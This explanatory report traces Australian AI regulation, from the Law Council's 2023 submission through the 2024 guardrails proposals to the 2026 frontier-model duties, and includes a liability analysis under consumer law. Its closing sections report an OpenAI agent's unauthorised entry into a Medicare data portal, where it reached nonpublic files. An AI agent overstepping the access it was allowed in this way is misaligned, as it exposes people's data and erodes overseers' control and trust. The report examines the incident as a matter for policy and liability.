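# The Law Council of Australia's 2023 submission on safe and responsible AI

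## The consultation and how the submission was written

*Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* is a submission dated 17 August 2023 by the Law Council of Australia, the national body of the legal profession, advising the federal government on regulating artificial intelligence (AI). The Law Council wanted binding rules where existing law falls short, but opposed a single economy-wide AI statute. The submission has 169 numbered paragraphs over 39 pages, on topics ranging from facial recognition to whether downloaded software counts as "goods". The same text is Appendix A to the Law Council's *Inquiry into the opportunities and impacts of the uptake of artificial intelligence* (2024), which it sent to a Senate committee nine months later.

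### The government's questions

The submission answered a discussion paper, also titled *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released on 1 June 2023. According to National Law Review, the government said the rapid rise of tools like ChatGPT had prompted it to ask what more it should do. In *Safe and responsible AI*, the industry minister, Ed Husic, called the safe use of AI "a balancing act the whole world is grappling with". A companion paper from the National Science and Technology Council, released the same day, covered the science of generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request.

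The department wanted to find gaps in Australia's existing rules and to hear what might fill them. It used "governance" to cover voluntary measures as well as law. It asked 20 questions, which the law firm Cornwalls reprinted in full for its clients in *Mind the Gap*. The first was about definitions. Others were about which risks existing regulation misses, whether government and business should face different rules, and whether Australia should ban any high-risk uses outright. The last seven were about a single approach, in which rules tighten as the potential harm rises, and the final question was whether that approach should be voluntary or compulsory.

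The Australian Government's consultation excluded jobs and skills, national security, purely military uses, and intellectual property, including copyright. The Law Council still addressed intellectual property. The department did include automated decision-making that involves no AI, as Cornwalls pointed out to clients. This suited the Law Council, which had much to say about Robodebt, the unlawful automated scheme that raised false welfare debts.

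Responses were originally due on 26 July, but the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) gives the closing date as 4 August. The Law Council's submission is dated thirteen days after that. On its *Published responses* page, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources counts 510 submissions and says it published 448 of them, though the page lists 447. A Senate committee used the lower figure in the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*. When the Department announced the interim response in January 2024, it put the number of submissions at "over 500" and counted 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables. People writing in a personal capacity sent about a fifth of the submissions, more than any other group.

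### The rules already in force

Australia had no general AI statute in 2023. It had three layers of rules, which the Law Council of Australia sets out at paragraph 33 of its submission, following the discussion paper.

The broadest layer was general laws on matters such as consumer protection, privacy, online safety and crime. Most of these are technology-neutral, so they apply whatever tool a person uses. A trader who misleads customers through an algorithm breaks the same law as one who misleads them in a brochure. There were also sector laws covering therapeutic goods, financial services, food safety and motor vehicles. A company selling AI software as a medical device, for instance, was already subject to specialist rules.

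The third layer was voluntary. Its main text was the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019). There are eight principles:

- human, societal and environmental wellbeing
- human-centred values
- fairness
- privacy protection and security
- reliability and safety
- transparency and explainability
- contestability
- accountability

For example, the contestability principle says that people significantly affected by an AI system should have a timely way to challenge the result. The principles did not compel anyone to provide one. In 2021 the department tested the principles with Australian businesses to learn where they were hard to apply. In October 2025 it published simpler guidance that develops them further and is organised around six practices.

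Australia's general laws applied to AI in principle, but it was unclear how far. According to the Australian Government, respondents to the consultation identified at least ten existing legal frameworks that might need updating or clarifying. Open questions included whether a person who makes a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording of someone, can be liable for misleading and deceptive conduct, and what remedy creators have if a developer trains a model on their work.

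### Terms in the debate

The Law Council favoured a definition of AI close to the British and European ones, because a separate Australian definition might deter trading partners (paragraphs 8 to 11). The British government described AI by two traits, adaptivity and autonomy. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 referred to a machine-based system that operates with varying autonomy and generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Law Council would have extended the definition to robots that act without real-time human supervision.

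*Soft law* means voluntary codes, principles and guidance that no court or regulator enforces as such. The AI Ethics Principles are soft law. A company faces no penalty for ignoring them, though it may well be breaking some other law.

*Targeted legislation* is a new law aimed at one identified harm, use or industry, such as a statute on facial recognition, which the Law Council supported in principle at paragraph 66. A comprehensive AI Act would instead cover AI across the whole economy in one statute, on the model of the European Union's, which was still a draft in August 2023.

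Under a *risk-based approach*, regulation is stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. The discussion paper sorted uses into low, medium and high risk. High risk meant effects that are "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and the department's examples were surgical robots and self-driving cars. Respondents gave parcel screening as an example of a use that needs no extra rules. The Australian Government found consensus among respondents that the approach was appropriate, but much less agreement on how to apply it, since people differ over what counts as high risk. The European draft addressed this by listing high-risk uses, including recruitment, medical devices and border control. A list is easier to apply than a general description, but it can miss high-risk uses that nobody anticipated.

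The Law Council of Australia thought the three tiers "prudent" (paragraph 91). But it did not want government to measure risk by the number of people affected, because a harm to a single person, such as a breach of fundamental rights, can still be major (paragraph 51).

*Automated decision-making* (ADM) is the use of a computer system, with or without AI, to make or help make a decision about a person. Commonwealth statutes usually call the system a "computer program", according to *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). ADM includes using a system to work out a Medicare rebate from fixed rules. It also includes using one to check a visa application for missing details and advise an official that the application is invalid, even though the official makes the decision.

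### Who wrote the submission

The Law Council was founded in 1933. Its members are 16 state and territory law societies and bar associations, plus Law Firms Australia. Through them it represented more than 90,000 lawyers in August 2023 and more than 104,000 by May 2024. Its board meets quarterly to set policy and has 23 directors, one from each of the 17 member bodies and six elected executives. Luke Murphy was president in 2023. The chief executive, James Popple, heads a secretariat in Canberra.

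A far smaller group shaped this submission than the 90,000 people the Law Council represents. The acknowledgements list four constituent bodies: the Law Society of New South Wales, the Queensland Law Society, the Law Society of South Australia and the Law Institute of Victoria. They also list the Law Council's Futures Committee and five Business Law Section committees, which cover competition and consumer law, digital commerce, intellectual property, media and communications, and privacy.

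No bar association is on that list, and neither is any committee on human rights or administrative law. The Victorian Bar did help with the Senate submission in 2024. On government use of ADM, the Law Council largely repeated recommendations from a submission it made in 2022. The business lawyers' interests are easier to see in the 2023 text, which has long passages on consumer guarantees, barriers to entry and compliance costs.

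### The letter from New South Wales

The New South Wales Law Society's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023) is a seven-page letter to Popple, dated 17 July, exactly a month before the Law Council's submission. The society's president, Cassandra Banks, signed it, and its Privacy and Data Law Committee contributed. Readers can see from the letter how the Law Council worked.

Paragraphs 20 to 28 of the submission set out what any new framework for AI should look like. Paragraphs 23 to 27 are the opening comments of the Law Society's letter, lightly edited. The Law Society had called for a framework that was "flexible, scalable, and future proof". The Law Council used these three terms as headings and kept nearly every sentence under them. A flexible framework would build on the risk and privacy assessments that organisations already carry out. A scalable one would fit with foreign rules,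 since data and cloud services cross borders. A future-proof one would rest on principles-based legislation that makes each entity in the AI supply chain legally responsible.

The edits are small, but most of them add emphasis on protecting intellectual property and information. Where the letter had "sufficient safeguards", the Law Council specified protection for intellectual property, confidential information and personal information. The Law Society wanted Australian organisations to be producers of AI as well as adopters, and the Law Council added "detectors of AI-misappropriation". The Intellectual Property Committee is a plausible source for both changes.

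The other four paragraphs have no counterpart in the letter. In paragraph 20 the Law Council asks for a "people-centric" framework with ways to contest decisions. In paragraph 21 it argues for precaution, based on experience with social media and privacy. It then calls for further regulation with "meaningful enforcement powers" (paragraph 22) and for technology neutrality (paragraph 28).

Outside this passage, the Law Council sometimes copied the letter, sometimes softened it and sometimes went the other way.

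| Subject | Law Society, July 2023 | Law Council of Australia, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Product stewardship: every party in the supply chain answers for the AI | Supported | Supported, almost word for word (41) |
| Restricting or banning uses in advance | Unnecessary for many risks, given the right incentives to detect and respond | Unnecessary "in most cases" (55) |
| Government's own use of AI | A higher standard than for business | No broad distinction between the two (99) |
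| Foreign models | The British approach may suit Australia in the short term | No particular model "at this stage" (83) |
| Explaining an automated decision | A report that the affected person can interrogate | A statement of reasons that a human can explain (109) |

"Detect and respond", in the second row, means relying on monitoring, compensation and penalties after harm occurs, instead of prohibition beforehand. The Law Council adopted the Law Society's four conditions for this approach: significant harm must be likely to be detected promptly, money must be an appropriate remedy, penalties must be substantial, and recovery must be likely enough to make companies careful. The Law Society's letter said that upfront restriction "is not" required if these conditions hold, but the Law Council changed this to "may not be" (paragraph 56).

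The clearest reversal concerns government. The Law Council argued that separate standards for the public and private sectors could cause confusion, particularly where private firms carry out public functions. Both bodies still wanted government to act as a model user. However, the Law Council kept the letter's remark that there are arguments for treating the two sectors differently in paragraph 98, then rejected a broad distinction between them in paragraph 99. The call for precaution in paragraph 21 is also hard to reconcile with the preference for "detect and respond" in paragraph 55. Joint drafting is the most likely reason for these inconsistencies. The submission is best read as a compromise among several groups of lawyers, so a single sentence from it is weak evidence of what the Law Council as a whole believed.

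### What the Law Council asked for

The executive summary, paragraphs 1 to 7, contains these requests to government:

- Take a stronger and more precautionary approach to AI where evidence shows that existing law is insufficient. Expand current statutes first, add targeted legislation where necessary, and do not rely on a voluntary code alone.
- Do not pass a comprehensive AI Act.
- Set up an interdepartmental taskforce to give technical advice, follow developments overseas, consult, and coordinate state and federal agencies.
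- In the short term, consider regulating high-risk AI. The priorities are biometric information (including facial recognition), "social scoring" of citizens, and AI-generated fakes and scams.
- Reform the law on ADM, including government's own use of it, so that decisions are transparent, open to review and consistent with administrative law, which requires government decisions to be lawful, fair and rational.
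- Adopt no foreign model for now. Study what other countries do and design an approach that fits Australia's constitution, existing laws and market.

The Law Council saw "significant merit" in government clarifying who bears the loss when AI does not perform as expected (paragraph 142), but the submission's summary does not mention liability.

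## Choosing between voluntary codes, existing laws and a single AI Act

The Law Council considered five ways to regulate AI: voluntary codes, binding rules imposed before harm occurs, general laws, laws for a particular industry, and a comprehensive AI Act. It found a use for the first four but rejected the AI Act. Other countries had explored bans, standalone AI statutes and specialist tribunals, but the Law Council thought any one of these alone would give inadequate protection (paragraph 17).

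### Soft law and hard law

The argument for soft law is that nobody knows how AI will develop, and a government can rewrite a voluntary code faster than Parliament can amend a statute. The Law Council of Australia accepted that codes are flexible, but thought they brought more risk and uncertainty, less transparency and too little accountability (paragraph 34). A code also works only if companies sign up and comply. The Law Council considered a code unlikely to be appropriate where conduct could do significant harm and companies have little incentive to prevent it (paragraph 35). For example, if a lender's software wrongly rejects some applicants, the lender loses a little business and the applicants may never learn why they were rejected, so a voluntary code gives nobody much reason to look for the fault.

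Binding rules set in advance (*ex ante* regulation) require lawmakers to tell harmful conduct from conduct that is neutral or useful, which they can rarely do with confidence while products are still changing. Targeted rules can go out of date quickly and stifle innovation (36). Part of the cost of compliance is also the same for small and large firms, but large firms can spread it over more sales, so heavy regulation may keep new firms out of the market (146).

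General laws already apply to new products, but businesses can find them hard to interpret. The Law Council wanted businesses to receive "sufficient guidance" on what these laws mean in practice (37).

The Law Council would support a new industry-specific law only where AI is causing, or is likely to cause, harm that existing law does not adequately address (39). It says government should look for such gaps first, taking account of reforms already under way (49). Otherwise a firm could face two sets of rules for the same conduct (50).

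### The case against an AI Act

At paragraph 45 the Law Council of Australia argued that countries had not agreed on how to regulate AI. It added that AI raises such a wide range of issues that Australia was unlikely to find a uniform approach to build on. At paragraph 46 it predicted that an AI Act would need significant revision in the short to medium term, for three reasons:

- AI programs and systems will change, possibly at an exponential rate.
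- Products everywhere have AI embedded in them.
- Cultural norms about acceptable uses of AI will change.

Changing technology and norms are problems for any law about AI, including the targeted laws the Law Council wanted. A facial recognition statute could become outdated as quickly as a single AI Act. Parliament can reduce the problem by putting principles in an Act and leaving the details to regulations, which ministers can amend more quickly. The Law Council recommended principles-based, technology-neutral legislation so that the law would not become redundant (27 and 28). Changing technology and norms are therefore stronger reasons against a detailed Act than against a comprehensive one.

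The better argument against a single AI Act is that AI can be embedded in products such as hearing aids, cars and accounting software, many of which already have a regulator. An economy-wide Act would either duplicate those regulators' work or need a long list of exceptions. The Law Council did not develop this point, but it is consistent with the Law Council's concern about overlapping rules at paragraph 50.

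The Law Council's opposition to an AI Act was also provisional. At paragraph 44 it opposed one "at this time", a qualification missing from its executive summary.

### The "multifaceted" alternative

Besides expanding current laws and adding targeted ones, the government would publish guidelines for companies in the short term (38). It would also ban uses with unacceptable risks and set mandatory standards (44).

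The European Union's Act also centres on bans and mandatory standards. As the Law Council of Australia explained to the Senate committee in May 2024, that Act bans uses such as social scoring. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, govern their data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. So the Law Council differed from the European Parliament more over where to put the rules than over what to require. If Australia's Parliament spreads the rules across many statutes, specialists who know each industry can apply them. But gaps become more likely, and a person harmed by AI may have to work out which of several laws applies.

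Much of the plan depended on a taskforce (47). For 18 months it would watch how binding AI laws worked in the European Union and China, and how guidelines worked in Singapore and the United States. It would also review federal and state laws and consult lawyers and technical experts. Then it could recommend reforms and say how urgent they were (48). If government had started at once, the recommendations would have arrived in early 2025. The Law Council did not want known problems to wait that long, so it urged government to commit to a duty to label AI-generated content as a "minimum regulatory step", even if other measures took time (80).

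Statutes commonly provide for a review after five years. The Law Council considered this insufficient for AI (53) and also wanted reviews to happen sooner, but it did not propose an interval.

Some of the lawyers who contributed wanted a gatekeeper to check AI software before release (156). The Law Council's model was the car industry, where manufacturers design, test and seek approval for a vehicle before the public can buy it. Most AI software goes through no similar process, though safety-critical software in aviation and automated vehicles does. The Law Council said government could consider formal testing if everyone clearly understood what counts as AI software and a highly specialist, independent body devised and ran the tests (158).

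The analogy with cars has limits, because a general-purpose model has many more uses than a car, its failures are harder to recognise, and its developer may update it soon after it passes a test. The Law Council's other example was Robodebt, which officials rolled out fully in September 2016, two months after a limited release had revealed inaccuracies (157). A test alone would not have prevented the full rollout, because the inaccuracies had already appeared. Someone outside the department needed the power to stop it, so the testing body's independence is the most valuable part of the proposal.

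The Law Council opposed rules that apply only to large providers, unless government had clear and compelling reasons for them (51). It gave five arguments:

- A small provider can grow very quickly, so rules aimed at today's large firms may miss the next source of harm.
- People deserve protection whatever the size of the company that harms them.
- Unequal rules distort competition, and may push customers towards smaller products that are more prone to causing harm.
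- Many organisations had already adopted voluntary safeguards, while smaller firms might lack the money or the incentive to do so.
- Any size threshold may be arbitrary, and regulators may not have the information to apply it.

### Precaution, or proof first?

Precaution usually means acting before the evidence of harm is complete. The Law Council of Australia supported it partly because citizens know far less about AI systems than the companies that run them, and often cannot afford to challenge abuses (21). Yet it also said government should establish a case for action before acting, compare the costs and benefits of the alternatives, and choose the one with the greatest net benefit to the community (29). It suggested that the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national competition regulator, study the AI market first, preferably for more than six months (135).

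These positions are partly compatible. The Law Council made precaution depend on evidence that existing law is insufficient (18), and government can find a gap in the law before anyone is harmed. Under paragraph 39, harm need only be likely to justify a new rule.

The remaining conflict is about timing. A long market study and an 18-month taskforce would take up much of the period when precaution is most useful, because companies would be deploying AI in the meantime. The Law Council knew this, and warned that Australia could fall behind if it monitored other countries "for too long" (90). But it never said how much evidence would be enough, so a minister could have cited the submission to support either acting or waiting.

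Another respondent, the Human Technology Institute (2023) at the University of Technology Sydney, devoted one recommendation to "an Australian AI Act" and another to an AI Commissioner. It also recommended a gap analysis and treated technology-neutral law as the default, so it shared much of the Law Council's reasoning. However, it saw an AI Act as an addition to existing law, whereas the Law Council saw it as an alternative.

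The Business Council of Australia (2023) said that laws applicable to AI already existed "in large part" and that the challenge was to understand their scope. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, in its *Response to the 'Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Australia'* discussion paper, mainly sought harmony with international frameworks so that the sector could keep growing. The Law Council agreed with both points but also wanted new binding rules.

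### From interim response to mandatory guardrails

In its interim response of January 2024, the Australian Government said it was still considering mandatory guardrails for the development and use of AI. Most of its immediate commitments were soft law. It would work with industry on a voluntary AI Safety Standard and on options for voluntary labels and watermarks on AI-generated material, and it would appoint expert advisers.

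The industry minister announced the advisers, called the AI Expert Group, in February 2024. Its members had backgrounds in law, ethics, technology and First Nations values, and they advised the industry department on guardrails for high-risk settings. The group's role was much narrower than that of the taskforce the Law Council had proposed, which would also have coordinated federal and state agencies. The group's term ran only to 30 June 2024, and the Law Council told the Senate committee that "longer-term arrangements are required".

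In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings*. The department concluded that Australia's regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" to respond to the distinct risks of AI. It noted that few Australian rules dealt with how companies develop AI, whereas specific rules cover gene and nuclear technologies. The paper proposed ten guardrails for developers of high-risk AI and for deployers, the organisations that use it. Developers and deployers would have to test systems, be open about how they develop and use them, and be accountable for managing the risks. These preventative duties would apply before people encountered a system.

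The department offered three ways to make the guardrails binding:

- **Domain-specific:** add them to existing regulatory frameworks.
- **Framework:** pass framework legislation and amend existing laws to go with it.
- **Whole of economy:** pass a new AI Act.

The first of these was closest to what the Law Council had recommended in 2023. The government was already doing related work, with $4.2 million in the 2024–25 Budget to clarify and strengthen laws affected by AI. Priority areas included health care, consumer law and copyright.

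It is hard to tell how much the Law Council contributed to this. The department reported an "overwhelming view in submissions" that voluntary compliance with the AI Ethics Principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings. In its summary and introduction, it attributed that view to respondents collectively, without naming the Law Council.

### The Law Council's reply in October 2024

As in 2023, the Law Society of NSW wrote to James Popple first. Its letter of 27 September, *Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), supported the department's plan to use principles to define high risk, because principles are flexible.

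The Law Council sent its own submission on 9 October and still opposed an AI Act. In a summary, *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024), it said that mandatory guardrails, "rather than a comprehensive AI-specific Act at this early stage", could reduce the likelihood of harm. This position ruled out the whole-of-economy option, an AI Act, but was compatible with either of the other two. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024), sent five days earlier, recommended an AI Act.

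The Law Council had nevertheless moved away from the technology neutrality it favoured in 2023. It now saw merit in AI-specific laws, provided that government limited them to high-risk uses and general-purpose AI until it could carry out a fuller review. On its page for the submission, *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), it also agreed with the department's "emphasis on preventative measures", although as recently as May it had told the Senate committee that a "detect and respond" model could reduce the need for restrictions in advance.

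### The guardrails stall

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, proposed in an interim report that government pause work on the mandatory guardrails, complete its analyses of gaps in current law, and treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort. In its response, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the Law Council of Australia supported the gap analyses and the "last resort" principle, and repeated its opposition to an AI Act. But it rejected the pause and wanted government to keep working on the guardrails "as a priority". Two years after its original submission, it no longer thought that binding rules for high-risk AI should wait for more study.

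The government released its National AI Plan in December 2025, the same month as the Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), dated 10 December. The plan did not take the ten guardrails forward. According to ARPS Media (2026), the government considered existing laws on matters such as privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and copyright sufficient, and would regulate only where necessary. An AI Safety Institute would monitor and advise. ARPS Media objected that gaps remained, including over deepfakes, generative AI and synthetic training data.

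The plan relied on existing law and avoided an AI Act, in line with the Law Council's position, but it left out the binding standards that the Law Council had always made part of that position. The government had also not settled on a single authority for AI. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) described AI as cutting across "all sectors and Government portfolios" and requiring coordination among them. An Office of AI followed in July 2026.

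### A regulator for frontier AI

On 10 November 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that AI companies would face safeguards he called "mandatory" (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards*, 2026). A new safety regulator would oversee them. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, the announcement was a response to an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to a Medicare data portal in June.

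The duties would apply to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The duties White lists are security controls during development and deployment, risk assessments, incident reports to government, third-party evaluation of models, and continuing disclosure of each company's safety and security framework. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes them as part of a planned law called the Australian AI Standards. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) adds that the regulator could impose significant penalties and that the government had set no date for introducing the bill.

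As announced, the frontier duties cover a handful of developers and leave out the many businesses that use AI. A bank that screens loan applicants with an ordinary model would have no new obligations. The standards are much closer to targeted legislation, and to the laws for general-purpose AI that the Law Council accepted in October 2024, than to the AI Act it opposed. Parliament could still broaden them by adding duties to the statute once there is a regulator to enforce them.

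Third-party evaluation also resembles the independent testing that the Law Council discussed. It would amount to testing before release, as with cars, only if the bill makes developers pass an evaluation before they launch a model.

EconoTimes reports that the government defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. The threshold is therefore formally based on capability rather than size, and would cover a small company with a leading model but not a huge retailer with a simple chatbot. The Law Council had accepted rules for a subset of an industry if its products were particularly risky (50), and the frontier threshold could meet that condition.

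In practice, few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, so the threshold will mostly apply to large or very well-funded firms. Some of the Law Council's objections to size-based rules therefore still apply. The new duties would not help people harmed by a less advanced model. Leading developers also tend to have safety policies already, while smaller ones may have none.

Its objection about fast-growing firms has less force, because the rules would cover a newcomer once it reached the frontier. But "most advanced" is a relative test. The rules could cover a model one year and not the next, when better models appear, even though it remains just as dangerous. A fixed measure of capability would avoid this, as would a power to designate particular systems, which the Law Council of Australia considered in a footnote to paragraph 51. It thought designation would let government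 extend rules quickly, but would make companies less willing to invest if they could not tell whether the rules would apply to them.

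## Deciding who is liable when AI causes harm

The frontier duties are meant to prevent harm, while liability law determines who pays if harm still occurs. The risk of having to pay gives companies a reason to be careful, and the Law Council wanted to rely on that incentive for most uses of AI. The incentive works only if an injured person can learn that AI was involved, find someone responsible, and sue under an applicable law.

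### Responsibility along the supply chain

An AI product usually passes through several companies. One trains the model, another builds an application on it, and a retailer or bank offers the application to customers. The Law Council of Australia wanted all of them to be legally responsible for the product (27 and 41). Companies would have to share enough information for each to understand the product it deploys. Regulators would also need access to check that risk controls were working.

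If a developer's model and a bank's careless settings both contribute to a loss, the customer still needs to know whom to sue, and the companies sharing responsibility need a rule for dividing the compensation. The Law Council said only that risk allocation should take account of bargaining power (20). Bargaining power matters because a large developer can write a contract that pushes losses onto a small customer.

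Existing law deals with part of the problem. Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) gives the example of a small business that pays a large supplier $1,000 a month for a chatbot, which then misleads the business's customers. The small business is liable to them even if it acted honestly. But because it paid less than $100,000, it is also a consumer of the chatbot and can seek a remedy from the supplier if the chatbot was not fit for purpose. This is harder than the customers' task of suing the business they dealt with, because the small business has to show a fault in software it probably cannot inspect. A duty of openness between companies would help the small business most.

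The Law Council also suggested that anyone who publishes an AI system should name a human contact, similar to a "public officer" (61). In Australian tax law, a company's public officer is personally answerable for the company's tax duties. The Law Council described its version only as a "nominated contact point". A regulator or injured person would know whom to write to, but the person named would not be liable for anything.

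### Labels on AI-made content

The Law Council's example of a dangerous fake was a voicemail that imitates a family member and asks for money or keys (74). Fakes also damage trust in genuine material, since jurors who know how convincing fakes can be may doubt a real video (75). Fraud laws apply after the event and depend on someone being able to detect the fake and find its maker, but the Law Council thought neither was guaranteed (77).

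The Law Council proposed a duty for creators and users of AI systems to disclose when AI had made content and, where possible, to name the system (80). People should not be able to remove this disclosure readily. In some contexts, creators and users would also have to disclose who had made and distributed the content. The Law Council left the details to consultation.

The Law Council's submission offered Article 52 of the European Union's draft AI Act as a starting point (82). That article required AI systems to be designed so that people knew they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious. Anyone who used AI to make a deepfake had to say so, with exceptions for law enforcement, free expression and the arts. The Law Council's wording was broader and covered any content "created using AI". By 2026 that could include an email that software helped to draft or a photo that a phone sharpened,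 and people would learn very little from a label on so much material. The European rule on deepfakes better fits the Law Council's concern about deception because it applies only to content that could pass as authentic.

A scammer will not label a fake voicemail. If honest publishers label their content, people may even trust an unlabelled fake more. The Law Council accepted that labels were not enough and also called for detection technology, public education and duties to take fakes down (78).

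In October 2025 Treasury could still refer businesses only to voluntary guidance on labelling AI-generated content, Guardrail 6 of the government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The Australian Consumer Law (ACL), the national statute on misleading conduct, unfair terms and defective goods, could provide a binding alternative. Section 134 lets a federal minister set standards requiring suppliers to provide specified information. The Law Council listed this power among the existing laws that could apply to AI (133) but did not connect it with labels. Such standards might work for companies that sell AI services, but not for individuals who post deepfakes.

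### What consumer law already covers

The ban on misleading or deceptive conduct is probably the ACL's most useful provision for AI, because a business can breach it without being at fault. Some respondents told Treasury that this was harsh on businesses whose AI "hallucinates", or produces false statements. Treasury disagreed, and said businesses must make sure the technology they use is fit for purpose. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission has already used the law against Trivago, a hotel comparison site whose algorithm produced misleading results. It won the case, and obtained penalties in 2022, two years after the judgment.

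Misleading by omission is harder to prove. A shop's chatbot that recommends appliances from the shop's own range does not necessarily mislead customers by failing to mention a cheaper rival, but it may if the shop lets them believe that the chatbot compares prices everywhere.

The rules on unfair contract terms limit how far a company can use its standard contract to shift losses onto consumers and small businesses. The Law Council's examples included a term excluding the provider's liability for its own negligence and an unclear consent to data use. Such terms were already void, and since 9 November 2023 companies have also faced substantial penalties for using them.

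Consumer guarantees require goods to be of acceptable quality and services to be provided with due care and skill. These standards are hard to apply to a product whose output depends on what the user types and may change over time. Treasury expected the uncertainty to shrink as people became familiar with AI and courts decided cases.

A manufacturer is also liable if goods are less safe than people are generally entitled to expect and someone is injured. The Law Council thought the definition of "manufacturer" was broad enough to include AI developers. It is less clear whether the rule covers psychological harm. Some respondents worried about chatbots that encourage self-harm, but the statute's definition of personal injury excludes mental harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Treasury noted an academic argument that such claims might still succeed, and said the safety-defect rules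 had not yet been applied to a case of psychological harm.

### Downloads and subscriptions

Several of these protections depend on whether software counts as "goods". The ACL's definition expressly includes computer software, and the Federal Court confirmed in a 2016 case against the games company Valve that this covers software supplied online. State and territory sale of goods Acts do not mention software. The Law Council cited *Gammasonics Institute v Comrad Medical Systems*, a 2010 New South Wales case, as authority that an intangible download is not goods under that state's Act (141). The same program might be goods if the seller supplied it on a disc. The difference between the ACL and the sale of goods Acts matters most to businesses making large purchases, because those purchases can fall outside the ACL's consumer guarantees.

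Many people now use AI through an online subscription, which may be a service rather than goods. Under the ACL, a transaction must be one or the other, and manufacturers are liable for safety defects only in goods. Someone injured after following a chatbot's advice might therefore have to prove a lack of due care and skill. Treasury also pointed to a finding in the Valve case that data a computer does not execute may not be goods. A court might have to decide whether a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, are data of this kind.

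Treasury found the ACL "generally well adapted" to AI, but suggested amending the definition of "goods" to clarify how the law treats digital products. It preferred this to creating a separate category like Britain's "digital content", which would leave courts with three categories to choose from when a device and an online service are sold together. It also suggested clarifying who counts as a manufacturer, and said the defences available to manufacturers might need technical changes. A manufacturer can currently escape liability if the defect did not exist when it supplied the goods, which is a problem when the manufacturer later installs a faulty update.

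Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* changed no law. Treasury says on the review's web page that federal, state and territory governments "will now consider" the findings. In a statement published by Treasury (2025) on 3 October, the minister promised to keep the ACL under review as agentic AI develops.

None of these amendments would make it much easier to prove what went wrong inside an AI system. The Law Council recognised that consumers cannot see incorrect decisions that AI makes about them, and that telling them AI was involved gives little redress. It named the European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive as a development to consider (130). The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in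 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The EU has kept a separate directive on defective products, which treats software as a product.

### The insurer and the unreliable driver

The Law Council of Australia adapted an example from an article by the legal scholar Mark Giancaspro to show how the law struggles with erroneous outputs (140). An insurer sells car insurance through a website, using software that assesses each applicant, sets the premium and issues a "smart contract", a program that carries out an agreement automatically. The software ignores one applicant's driving history and classes the person as a reliable driver because of social or professional achievements it found online. A human agent would have refused the policy.

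The insurer might rely on the doctrine of mistake, under which a court can set aside a contract if a party misunderstood something fundamental. But neither party misunderstood what the agreement would do. The insurer's software made a decision, as it was written to do, and an irrational decision does not fall within any recognised category of mistake. The Law Council said that this result "seems absurd", since no reasonable insurer would mean to cover an untrustworthy driver.

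Holding the insurer to the policy looks less absurd from the driver's perspective. The driver answered the questions honestly and paid the premiums. If the insurer could cancel after a crash, the driver would discover too late that the policy was worthless. The insurer chose the software, could have limited the data it used, and saved money by not employing an agent. Leaving the loss with the insurer also fits the Law Council's principle that whoever deploys AI should be accountable for it, and the insurer could still seek compensation from the developer. The case for releasing the insurer would be much stronger if the driver had known about the fault and exploited it.

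Treasury's review did not resolve the example, because financial products were outside its scope. A separate Act contains similar consumer protections for those products.

### Responding after the harm

The Law Council set four conditions for relying on "detect and respond": detection must be prompt, money must be an adequate remedy, penalties must be substantial and recovery must be likely (56). To improve the chance of detection, it suggested that companies disclose that they had carried out a risk assessment, though not necessarily its contents (57).

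A shop's chatbot that quotes the wrong price meets the conditions fairly well. The customer sees the error on the bill, a refund fixes it, the Australian Consumer Law provides penalties, and the shop is easy to find.

The Medicare breach of 2026 is a harder case. The Law Council wrote its conditions three years earlier, so this report, not the Law Council, applies them here. On 18 June an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, entered a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) says the agent reached public and nonpublic files. OpenAI informed the government in September and has said the incident was unintentional, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

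The government learned of the breach more than ten weeks after it happened, and only because the developer told it. A named contact at OpenAI would not have helped, because officials did not know they had anything to ask about. Earlier notice might not have been enough either, because Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra too.

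Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI could pay for the investigation, but money is a poor remedy here because it would not restore confidence in government systems. The conditions concern significant harm, so they arguably do not apply. On that reading, a company would face no consequences for a serious near miss, which is often the best warning of a worse accident.

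The company can be fined only if there was a breach of the law, however rich or easy to identify it is. It is unclear that anyone broke the law, because offences of unauthorised computer access generally depend on what a person intended or knew. When an AI agent acts unexpectedly, there may be no person who had the required intent or knowledge.

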